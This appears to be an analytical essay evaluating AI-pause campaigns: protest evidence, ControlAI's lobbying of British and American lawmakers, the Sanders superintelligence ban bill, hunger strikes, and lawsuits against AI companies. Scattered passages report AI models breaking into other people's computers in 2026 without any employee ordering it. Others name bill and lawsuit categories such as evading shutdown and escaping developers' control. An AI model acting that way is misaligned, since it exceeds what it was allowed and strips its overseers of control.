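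Turnout at protests is another measure of the gap. If 51% of British adults favour a pause, that is about 28 million people. The London march of February 2026 drew about 300 at its peak, or roughly one marcher for every 90,000 supporters. Most people never march for anything, so low turnout doesn't prove that the supporters are insincere, but a minister can safely ignore them until some write letters, give money or change their vote.

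PauseAI is right that public disagreement isn't the main obstacle, and it lists a lack of urgency among the obstacles. A project that only raised support from 48% to 52% would accomplish very little. It would matter much more to persuade a tenth of existing supporters to make AI the issue that decides their vote, though I expect that would be much harder.

### Testing messages about AI risk

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction or present harms, and some worry that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already hurting. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits.

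Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This is good news for the alliances that Ellen wants, because a group that warns of extinction doesn't seem to take concern away from artists or workers. Participants remained much more worried about present harms whichever headlines they read, which suggests that present harms are the easier way to start a conversation with a stranger. But Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read the headlines, and a campaign needs those opinions to last for months and withstand the industry's reply.

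Public events are even harder to learn from, because the audience has chosen to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at an event at Harvard using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. Before anyone had spoken, the median answer for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was already between 40% and 60%. An organiser can learn very little from such an audience's views after a talk about how the same talk would affect people who hadn't chosen to come. Such events might still be useful for recruiting volunteers.

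### What radical groups do to moderate ones

The best evidence on the effects of protest comes from other movements. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme protest usually reduces support for a movement. Across six experiments on causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion, participants liked a movement less when it blocked highways or vandalised property. The dilemma is that such actions also attract the most attention.

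However, the damage may not spread to a movement's other groups. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the radical flank effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with 2,772 participants in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate. All participants read the same description of a moderate group. The researchers varied the description of a second group in the same movement, including how radical its tactics and agenda were.

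The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, but not when the other group only had a radical agenda. According to the researchers, this happened because the moderate group looked more reasonable beside the radical one and participants identified with it more. On this evidence, PauseAI would gain no support from a second group that merely demanded a permanent ban, but might gain some from one that broke the law. The finding covers support for the moderate group, not whether its demands become law.

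That finding also comes from people who had just read two short descriptions side by side. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The researchers found no clear change in support for climate policies.

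An increase of about three points is small, and the study had no comparison group of people who were not exposed to the protests. Other climate news that month, such as the UN summit in Egypt, might have raised both awareness of one organization and support for the other. The study is still some evidence against a severe backlash, at least over a few weeks and toward an organization the public already knew.

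### Whether protest changes votes

Politicians care more about votes than about sympathy for Friends of the Earth. It is hard to show that protest changes votes, because large protests happen where many people already agree with the protesters. Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott used rainfall to address this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, and where it fell had nothing to do with local politics. The researchers compared rainy and dry counties that had been equally likely to get rain that day.

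Where it stayed dry, more people came to the rallies, the local movement was stronger afterwards and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections. Each additional protester brought an estimated 7 to 14 additional Republican votes. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. The design is clever, because rain on a single day is unlikely to have changed an election 18 months later except through its effect on the rallies. But rain falls on whole regions at once, so there were far fewer independent comparisons than counties, and the exact number of votes per protester is somewhat uncertain.

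Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of the civil rights movement, found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972, while violent protests helped the Republicans. Nonviolent protests shifted news coverage and public opinion most when police or white mobs attacked the protesters.

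### How far this carries over to AI

At the Tea Party's ratio, a march of 300 people would bring between 2,100 and 4,200 votes, enough to decide a very close race for a seat in Congress. The AI movement is unlikely to match that ratio soon. In almost every district, Tea Party supporters could vote for a Republican candidate who agreed with them, and the first rallies led to local groups that kept working until the election. Supporters of an AI pause have a bill and a few champions in Congress, but most districts have no candidate who supports a pause.

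The civil rights comparison is even weaker. Those protesters were demanding rights that others already had, and television viewers could see police beating them for it, whereas the harm that AI protesters fear most has not happened. Congress could also grant the main civil rights demands by itself, but a worldwide halt needs at least the American and Chinese governments. Even if protest moved American votes as much as it did in the 1960s, it would bring only the American government into negotiations.

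Climate change is the closest match to AI, since it too involves a global danger, strong commercial interests and expert warnings. But in 2022 most British people already had an opinion about climate change, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century. A moderate group can benefit from contrast with radicals only if people know it exists and can tell the two apart. Many people who see Stop AI block an office door will never have heard of PauseAI, and may conclude that this is what opponents of AI are like. Radical AI groups therefore have little reason to assume from these experiments that they are helping the moderates.

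Existing public support may partly make up for this. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, whereas much climate protest tries to win over people who disagree. AI campaigners mainly need to make the issue matter more to people, and attention is the most reliable effect of protest. Organisers could test this fairly cheaply by listing 20 similar towns, holding demonstrations in ten chosen at random, and asking people in all 20 before and after whether AI would affect their vote. Twenty towns would be enough to detect only a large effect, but the results would still be better evidence about AI protest than findings from Tea Party protests.

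## Campaigns aimed at lawmakers and at AI companies

Nobody has yet run such an experiment on AI protest, so campaigners have to learn mostly from what AI campaigns have achieved since 2023. These campaigns follow two theories of change. ControlAI persuades lawmakers one at a time, usually in private meetings, and hopes to turn their support into law. Stop AI and Stop the AI Race publicly pressure companies and their staff. PauseAI does some of both.

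### Briefing lawmakers one by one

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. ControlAI first designs policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It then informs everyone involved in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and asks each to take a position. The policies include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on AI that can hack or automate AI research, as well as a licensing requirement for developers of advanced systems. Before running a system, companies would also have to show that it would not use a forbidden capability.

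ControlAI (2026) argues that governments will make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence only if they take it as seriously as nuclear war, and that most decision-makers have barely heard of the danger. Its plan therefore starts with raising awareness, moves on to national laws, and is meant to end with a treaty, with a coalition of countries using inspections and sanctions to stop everyone else from building superintelligence.

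For a single politician, the sequence is:

1. ControlAI gets in touch, usually without an introduction.
2. A member of its staff explains the risk of extinction in a meeting.
3. The politician signs a statement.
4. The politician speaks about the subject in public.
5. The politician acts in Parliament, for example by tabling an amendment.

A pilot in Britain won more than 20 signatures in under three months. In 2026 lgonza and a co-author published an evaluation of the larger campaign that followed. They report that ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it started in December 2024. Sixteen months later, 125 British politicians had signed, with only about three staff working on the campaign. The staff had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians they met who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The evaluators call this one of the fastest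 and most efficient campaigns in recent British politics, and recommend giving ControlAI more money.

The two evaluators are not independent of ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. Their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. They disclose all of this, invite criticism, and give enough numbers for a reader to check much of their argument.

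The conversion rate is impressive, but it covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI wrote to every lawmaker, and those willing to spend half an hour discussing human extinction were probably more sympathetic than the rest. Some signatures also came from outside the meetings. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different, undecided politicians, a 48.5% conversion rate would have produced only about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so politicians must have signed by email or before their meeting began.

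Meetings still worked far better than mass emailing. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which led to five to ten signatures, according to the evaluation. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. Some of the emails may have helped ControlAI get meetings, but a small group choosing between the two should probably start with meetings.

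### Whether the campaign was unusually fast

The claim that the campaign won support quickly depends on which politicians are counted. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sit in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so only about 47 are MPs. By comparison, the People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union, won the support of 87 MPs in about a year.

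The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight campaigns. Two of them recruited local councillors or voters instead of national politicians. Two others, the Conservative Environment Network and Results UK, built up loose memberships over 15 and 40 years. For the remaining four, the evaluation's own figures give these rates:

| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
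| The Big Ask, for a climate law | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| ControlAI | Signed a statement | About 47 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Backed the bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | About 50 | 36 | 1.4 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs less than half as fast as the People's Pledge and at the same pace as Zero Hour. The comparison with Zero Hour slightly favours ControlAI, because Zero Hour's pace is averaged over five years and was faster in its best months. ControlAI used about 48 months of staff time to recruit its 93 supporters at Westminster, or roughly two supporters per person per month. The People's Pledge did about as well, and Zero Hour may have done better, though it also had 75,000 registered supporters to help.

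The evaluation also states that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of parliamentarians, more than the 6.8% of councillors who signed a pledge on Palestine in two months. The 8.9% seems to come from dividing all 125 signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Westminster houses. Only 93 of the signatories sit in those houses, which makes the share 6.6%.

ControlAI had a harder start than the others. In late 2024, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. The People's Pledge had a wealthy donor as its chairman and won Boris Johnson's support within ten days. Polls already showed that 61% of the public wanted a referendum. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. The evaluators also picked well-known and fairly successful campaigns, so an average place among them is a good result for an unfamiliar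 cause, though not a record.

The statement the 125 politicians signed says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It doesn't mention a pause or a ban. The evaluation rates signing it as a high level of commitment. That seems generous, because a Labour MP who signed was asking a Labour government to do what it had already promised. Many of the signatories may well support a halt, but we can't tell that from their signatures.

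### From signatures to law in Britain

Between October 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers disclosed 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, while ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister. The records are incomplete, so the true number of industry meetings is higher. The science and technology department held 314 of the disclosed meetings, about five a week. The evaluators acknowledge that it is normal for ministers to meet companies, but ministers control most of what Parliament votes on, and ControlAI has put most of its effort into backbenchers and peers.

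Its supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency that threatened many lives, vital infrastructure or national security. The Commons had not considered it when the evaluation came out.

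On 8 September Sobel went further and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace or get around human authorities. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help someone build such a system.

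Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is better evidence of support for a halt than the 125 signatures because its signatories explicitly asked for a ban. But they make up only about 5% of the two houses, so the campaign still has far to go.

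The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills hardly ever pass unless the government makes time for them. ControlAI has therefore taken politicians through all five stages of its sequence without changing the law. The evaluators admit that it is not yet clear whether this support will turn into policy, so their confidence about cost-effectiveness is premature. Nobody has measured how much a signature raises the chance of a law, which a donor would need to know.

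ControlAI is now repeating the method elsewhere. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and Parliament held several hearings on the risks of superintelligence. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period, with slightly more than one full-time employee.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

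The American bill is more detailed than the British one and goes much further. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The two versions went to the Senate's commerce committee and the House's oversight committee.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed before it reached Congress. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The later version covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most of them. The first wording would have banned AGI as well, while the second would let companies build systems that equal people but don't surpass them. Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity.

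Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds unauthorised cyberattacks and evading shutdown commands to the list. After the attack on Hugging Face, a strict regulator could apply this part of the ban to existing models, before anyone has built a superintelligence.

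The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is ten times the limit in the MIRI team's draft treaty, and high enough to allow training a model like DeepSeek-V3. The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or release one that wasn't already public. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous fault. The department would supervise such repairs, but the pause would begin before the department exists.

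Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) explains that the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. The conditions for ending the pause have little to do with whether AI has become safer. A president who disliked the pause could end it within months by hiring quickly and writing weak rules, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty. The treaties that Finke compared have a similar gap.

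Penalties would depend on who broke the law:

- The 20-year maximum prison term would apply to people who recklessly broke certain provisions. Sanders and Casar compare it to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.
- Employees who didn't make the decisions could lose the right to work in the industry for 10 years.
- Companies could face what the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a court case would force the company to dissolve and stop doing business for good.

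These penalties should deter American companies, but they do nothing about foreign ones. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Casar said some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. This is the arms-race argument again, and the bill would start the pause without waiting for China.

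### Supporters, opponents and the election

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times, they include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse their ban, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, called for a more measured approach. Most of Congress will be much harder to persuade than this group, which already worries about superintelligence.

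The day before Sanders introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He meant AI in general, but one of his executive orders rules out compulsory licences before a model's release, and the bill's charters would be such licences.

On 4 November, the day after Democrats won both houses, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Ansari was one of the original sponsors, so her post is weak evidence of what the rest of the party thinks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is a big change from 2025,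 when hardly any Americans raised the subject with pollsters unprompted. But the question combined AI with data centres, and many of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

The bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders has to introduce his again. It will then need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster and, if Trump vetoes it, two-thirds of each house. Without many Republican votes, it can't become law before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind. Until then, campaigners could reasonably count committee hearings or more sponsors as progress, though neither would halt AI development.

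The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower proposal that members of both parties sponsored in July, has better prospects. It would make companies keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues offer little support for any hope among campaigners that the Sanders bill makes this one look moderate. In those experiments, a radical agenda without radical tactics did not help the moderate group.

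### How much of the bill came from campaigners

Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report, describes ControlAI as the author of the British bill and an adviser on the American one. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also wrote that it had shared a draft of its own with congressional offices in both parties.

Opponents have overstated ControlAI's role in Sanders's bill. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeats a claim that ControlAI drafted the bill in London, but the TIME report it quotes as proof says only that ControlAI "consulted" on it. RedState also points out that Jaan Tallinn, who led an early round of investment in Anthropic, supports ControlAI. That connection is relevant, but a ban on superintelligence seems unlikely to enrich an investor in Anthropic.

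The texts are better evidence. The American bill restricts precursors, as ControlAI's plan does, and its charters resemble the licences ControlAI asks for. The American and British definitions both include AI that could overpower the government. So many similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence, although other researchers use some of the same ideas.

The pause probably did not come from ControlAI's draft. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti writes that the draft would let other AI development continue, and that merely slowing down "would do nothing" about the threat. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced a bill in March to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed broad AI laws. When Sanders's office announced the superintelligence bill, it cited the break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and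 Meta.

ControlAI therefore seems to have influenced what the bill says, and perhaps when Sanders wrote it. He might well have proposed something similar without ControlAI, given his interest in the subject and the events of that summer. Crediting ControlAI with the whole bill would require someone who worked on the bill to say that Sanders had not planned a ban before the briefings.

### Marches and blockades

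Campaigns aimed at companies can succeed without majority support because a few executives can stop most frontier training. These executives depend on employees who are hard to replace. Public protest might sway the executives by damaging a company's reputation or making its staff uneasy.

Turnout has grown a lot from a very low start:

| Date | Place | Organisers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | PauseAI | About 20 |
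| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 200 |
| December 2026 | London | Several groups, with Amnesty International's support | Hundreds |

Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the San Francisco march the largest AI safety protest in the United States up to then, and reports that earlier ones had drawn closer to 25 people. The London figures are harder to compare because PauseAI organised the first two protests alone, while the later ones also drew supporters of other groups, some of whom care more about the power of technology companies than about extinction.

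Most of the growth in London also came before July 2026. The Hugging Face break-in gave campaigners more publicity than they had ever had, but turnout in December was still in the hundreds. "Hundreds" could mean 250 or 900, so turnout may have grown, but by far less than the fifteenfold increase of the previous two years. The movement may already have recruited most of the people in London who will march about AI without stronger prompting.

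Stop AI relies on disruption rather than large crowds. Its members began blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office in October 2024. Blocking an office door can't interrupt a training run in a distant data centre, so the tactic has to work through press coverage or by influencing employees who meet the protesters on their way in. Both of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed security failures, not blockades. No evidence has emerged that the blockades made OpenAI's staff more willing to accept a pause, though they might have. Arrests and court cases also take up much of a small group's time.

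### The hunger strikes

In September 2025 campaigners went on hunger strike outside two AI companies. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop at once. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet protested for two and a half weeks outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked only that Google promise to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop.

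Trazzi and Sheremet gave up for health reasons before Google had agreed to anything. But Trazzi regards the strike as a success, partly because it attracted a lot of press coverage and partly because of an answer Demis Hassabis gave four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. When a journalist asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies took part, Hassabis replied, "I think so."

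The strike could have caused this answer in two ways. Coverage of the strike may have made a conditional pause familiar enough for a journalist to ask about it, or Hassabis may have heard that Google employees supported the strikers. The second is plausible because Trazzi says that support from Google employees was crucial to the strike. But Hassabis might have given the same answer without the strike. In 2023 he signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so he may already have agreed with the idea.

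Other company leaders made similar remarks at about the same time. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, collects several. In December 2025 Elon Musk said that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, although neither hunger strike took place outside his company, xAI. In February 2026, the month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. If Musk and Amodei said such things without facing Trazzi's demand, Hassabis might have done the same. The strike may still have prompted the question, which would be a smaller but real achievement.

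Hassabis's answer also fell well short of the demand. In reply to a hypothetical question, he agreed that he would probably speak up for a pause. He did not commit Google to one, and Google has published no policy on what it would do if its rivals stopped.

### Pressing the staff

Trazzi kept the same demand for Stop the AI Race. He told Understanding AI that he wanted the San Francisco march to make a demand that company leaders and employees could support, rather than to draw the biggest possible crowd. His main audience was people who had joined Anthropic because they thought it would scale up responsibly. Anthropic had disappointed them a month before the march.

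The demand leaves the details of a pause open, which helped Trazzi bring together people who would argue about them. For the same reason, campaigners can learn little from a company's agreement about what the company would accept in a negotiation.

Employees' views do seem to be changing. "Pacing the Frontier" came out four months after the march, and by September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for pacing AI development. An Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned that month and said that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is consistent with Trazzi's strategy, but the employees had also watched their own companies' models break into other people's computers, which was probably a stronger reason than a march of 200 people. Many of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also didn't want a pause.

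Even a vague promise from an executive can help campaigners in Washington. In March, Sanders's office quoted Hassabis and Amodei in support of the data-centre bill. In September, it listed companies' statements that they would stop if their technology became too dangerous, and argued that none had done enough to back up those statements. A protest that gets a weak promise from a company may therefore do more to help a lawmaker regulate the company than to change its behaviour.

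### What would show that a campaign worked

Campaigners naturally notice the good things that happen after their campaigns. Four kinds of evidence would make a claim of success more convincing:

- Testimony or documents from the people who made the decision, especially those with no reason to flatter the campaign. The journalist in Davos could say where the question came from, for example.
- Distinctive details that pass from the campaign's demands into the result. ControlAI has some evidence of this kind for both bills, and Trazzi has a little, since Hassabis answered a question about a conditional pause.
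- A comparison with similar people or companies that the campaign left alone. Musk's remark counts against the hunger strike on this test.
- A forecast that the campaigners publish before they start, saying what they expect to happen by a certain date and how likely it would be without them.

A result also means more if someone had to give something up. Anthropic's delay of its next model is a much bigger concession than an answer at a conference. But no campaign can show from the timing alone that it caused the delay, because too many other things could have. In the month before Amodei announced the delay, nonprofits sued Anthropic, more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling the company unsafe, and Democrats won Congress, all while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may also have thought that the next model needed more work.

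ControlAI could test its method properly, at almost no cost, during its planned expansion to the remaining G7 countries. Because it can't brief a whole parliament at once, it could pick 325 members of a 650-seat chamber at random to contact first and leave the others for six months. If one in ten accepted a meeting and half of those signed, the first group would have about 16 signatures, compared with perhaps two or three in the second. It would be more useful to compare what all the members of each group said and did in the chamber during those months, which official records already cover. Sixteen new supporters would probably be too few to reveal a change in votes, but they might be enough to show whether briefings lead to more speeches, questions and amendments.

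There are too few companies for an experiment like that. Campaigners could instead survey employees anonymously before and after a protest, and ask whether they would refuse to work on a training run if their company broke a promise to pause. A change in the answers wouldn't prove that the protest caused it, since employees would also see other news in those weeks. The survey would at least test the most important part of Trazzi's strategy, because executives have little reason to fear employees who sign letters and then go back to work.

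## Lawsuits and alliances with other affected groups

A court order is much harder for executives to ignore than a letter from their staff. In 2023 Ellen applied for funding on the site Manifund to help people sue AI companies over harm they had already suffered. Ellen's main argument was that an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, requires no new law or international agreement. People with present complaints also have standing, the right to sue that comes from an injury of one's own, whereas extinction has not yet injured anyone. An illustrator, for example, can show a judge which pictures a company copied.

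### Ellen's plan and its critics

Ellen wanted to use the courts to restrict three things:

- The data that companies copy to train their models. Ellen put this first because breaches of copyright, privacy and contract are fairly easy to prove, and counted more than 25 organisations already acting for the people affected.
- Harmful uses of the models. Liability is harder to prove here, partly because outside developers accept terms of service when they build on a company's model.
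- Computing that pollutes, from mines and chip factories to data centres. Ellen expected years to pass before any organisation sued over this.

Ellen asked for only $40,000 to start, to cover six months' pay, then $40,000 to $48,000 for any of four further projects, such as research for a European copyright case. Each successful lawsuit would make it more expensive for AI companies to expand. Ellen based this plan on the work of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that sued one American coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. But utilities could switch to gas, which was getting cheaper, while an AI company that wants to lead has no substitute for a better model.

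Ellen warned in the application that a badly prepared lawsuit is a serious danger. If a judge dismisses it, the decision can guide later judges and may prevent the same group from suing that company again. A commenter, J C, asked how suing people could cause less conflict than working with them, and would rather have paid Ellen to lead a protest march.

Other critics doubted that such cases would do much to reduce extreme risks. An AI that runs on nuclear power is as dangerous as one that runs on coal. Courts also usually act after an injury, whereas a dangerous model might first do harm inside the laboratory. Supporters replied that environmentalists gladly help neighbours who sue over a coal plant because it would spoil their view. That reply is persuasive if the lawsuit stops the plant, but not if the owner can settle by planting trees to hide it.

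Some critics also feared that lawsuits would alienate sympathetic employees at the companies. Ellen thought a decade of good relations had achieved little. Employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" after three years of lawsuits against their employers, so the suits can't have turned everyone against a slowdown. But safety campaigners brought few of those suits.

### What the copyright cases changed

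Lawsuits over data have gone furthest. In June 2025 two federal judges in California considered whether training on copyrighted books is fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence that its models hurt their sales, but warned that such training would often be illegal.

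According to Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later suit over song lyrics and sheet music, Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million pirated copies of books from two websites. With a trial over piracy approaching, the company agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026. Under the terms in *Anthropic proposed final settlement* (2026), authors give up only past claims, and they keep any claims about what the models produce. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files, but not the models.

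There is no sign that the settlement delayed any of Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* says the company's share sale could value it at $1.4 trillion, and the settlement is about 0.1% of that. Alsup's ruling also let Anthropic continue cheaply by buying legal copies of books. At an assumed $20 a book, one copy of each of seven million titles would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement.

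The law is still unsettled. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that the company ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but it distinguished that tool from generative AI. New suits keep coming:

- Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reports that the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six companies in December 2025.
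- More than 100 authors who had opted out of the settlement sued Anthropic in June 2026. Eagle Country's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* says they want up to $150,000 for each of nearly 500 works, which would come to at most about $75 million.

The authors in the June case also want an injunction. An order to stop using a model trained on pirated books would hurt a company much more than another payment. Without injunctions, copyright law mainly makes data more expensive, which matters most to small developers. Higher data costs might leave fewer companies in the race, which usually makes the race safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but they wouldn't stop the leaders.

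Copyright also divides people who might otherwise join in opposing the AI companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in a court brief that making fair use depend on where data came from would threaten uses that benefit the public (EFF, 2026). Many artists want the courts to impose that condition.

### Suits over harm to users

Families have had some success with the second of Ellen's routes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her teenage son's suicide. *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product, so the family could argue its design was defective. The two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026).

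Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, count seven more product-liability suits against OpenAI in one month. OpenAI is contesting other claims, including those brought by survivors and victims' families after a shooting at Florida State University. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the shooting claims.

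These cases give companies a strong reason to protect teenagers and people in distress, but little reason to stop training larger models, since a more capable model may well be better at recognising a user in danger. Lawsuits are also slow. Batt and Dinçer describe the US government's monopoly case against Meta, which the government began in 2020 and lost five years later, partly because the market had changed. If an AI case took as long, companies would release several new generations of models before it ended.

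### The request to freeze five developers

The nonprofits that sued on 12 November 2026 asked for a halt directly. They are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The defendants are seven legal entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want two orders:

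1. The companies may not develop or deploy systems more capable than their most capable ones on the day of filing.
2. AI systems may not, on their own, conduct or direct research aimed at building more capable systems.

People could keep using today's chatbots. The first order would be hard to apply, because a new model may be better at chemistry but worse at hacking, and the judge would have to decide whether it is more capable overall. If the order gives each company its own ceiling, a company that is behind could also never catch up. Developers that aren't defendants, including all the Chinese ones, could carry on. The second order is clearer, since a court could at least ask who chose the experiments.

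California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and lets plaintiffs rely on breaches of other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Three are the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The other two are self-improvement by AI systems and the development of AGI or superintelligence.

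The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or property of a whole community. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) mentions another law that should help the plaintiffs, which prevents California developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously. That could matter a lot for the break-ins of 2026, which no employee ordered.

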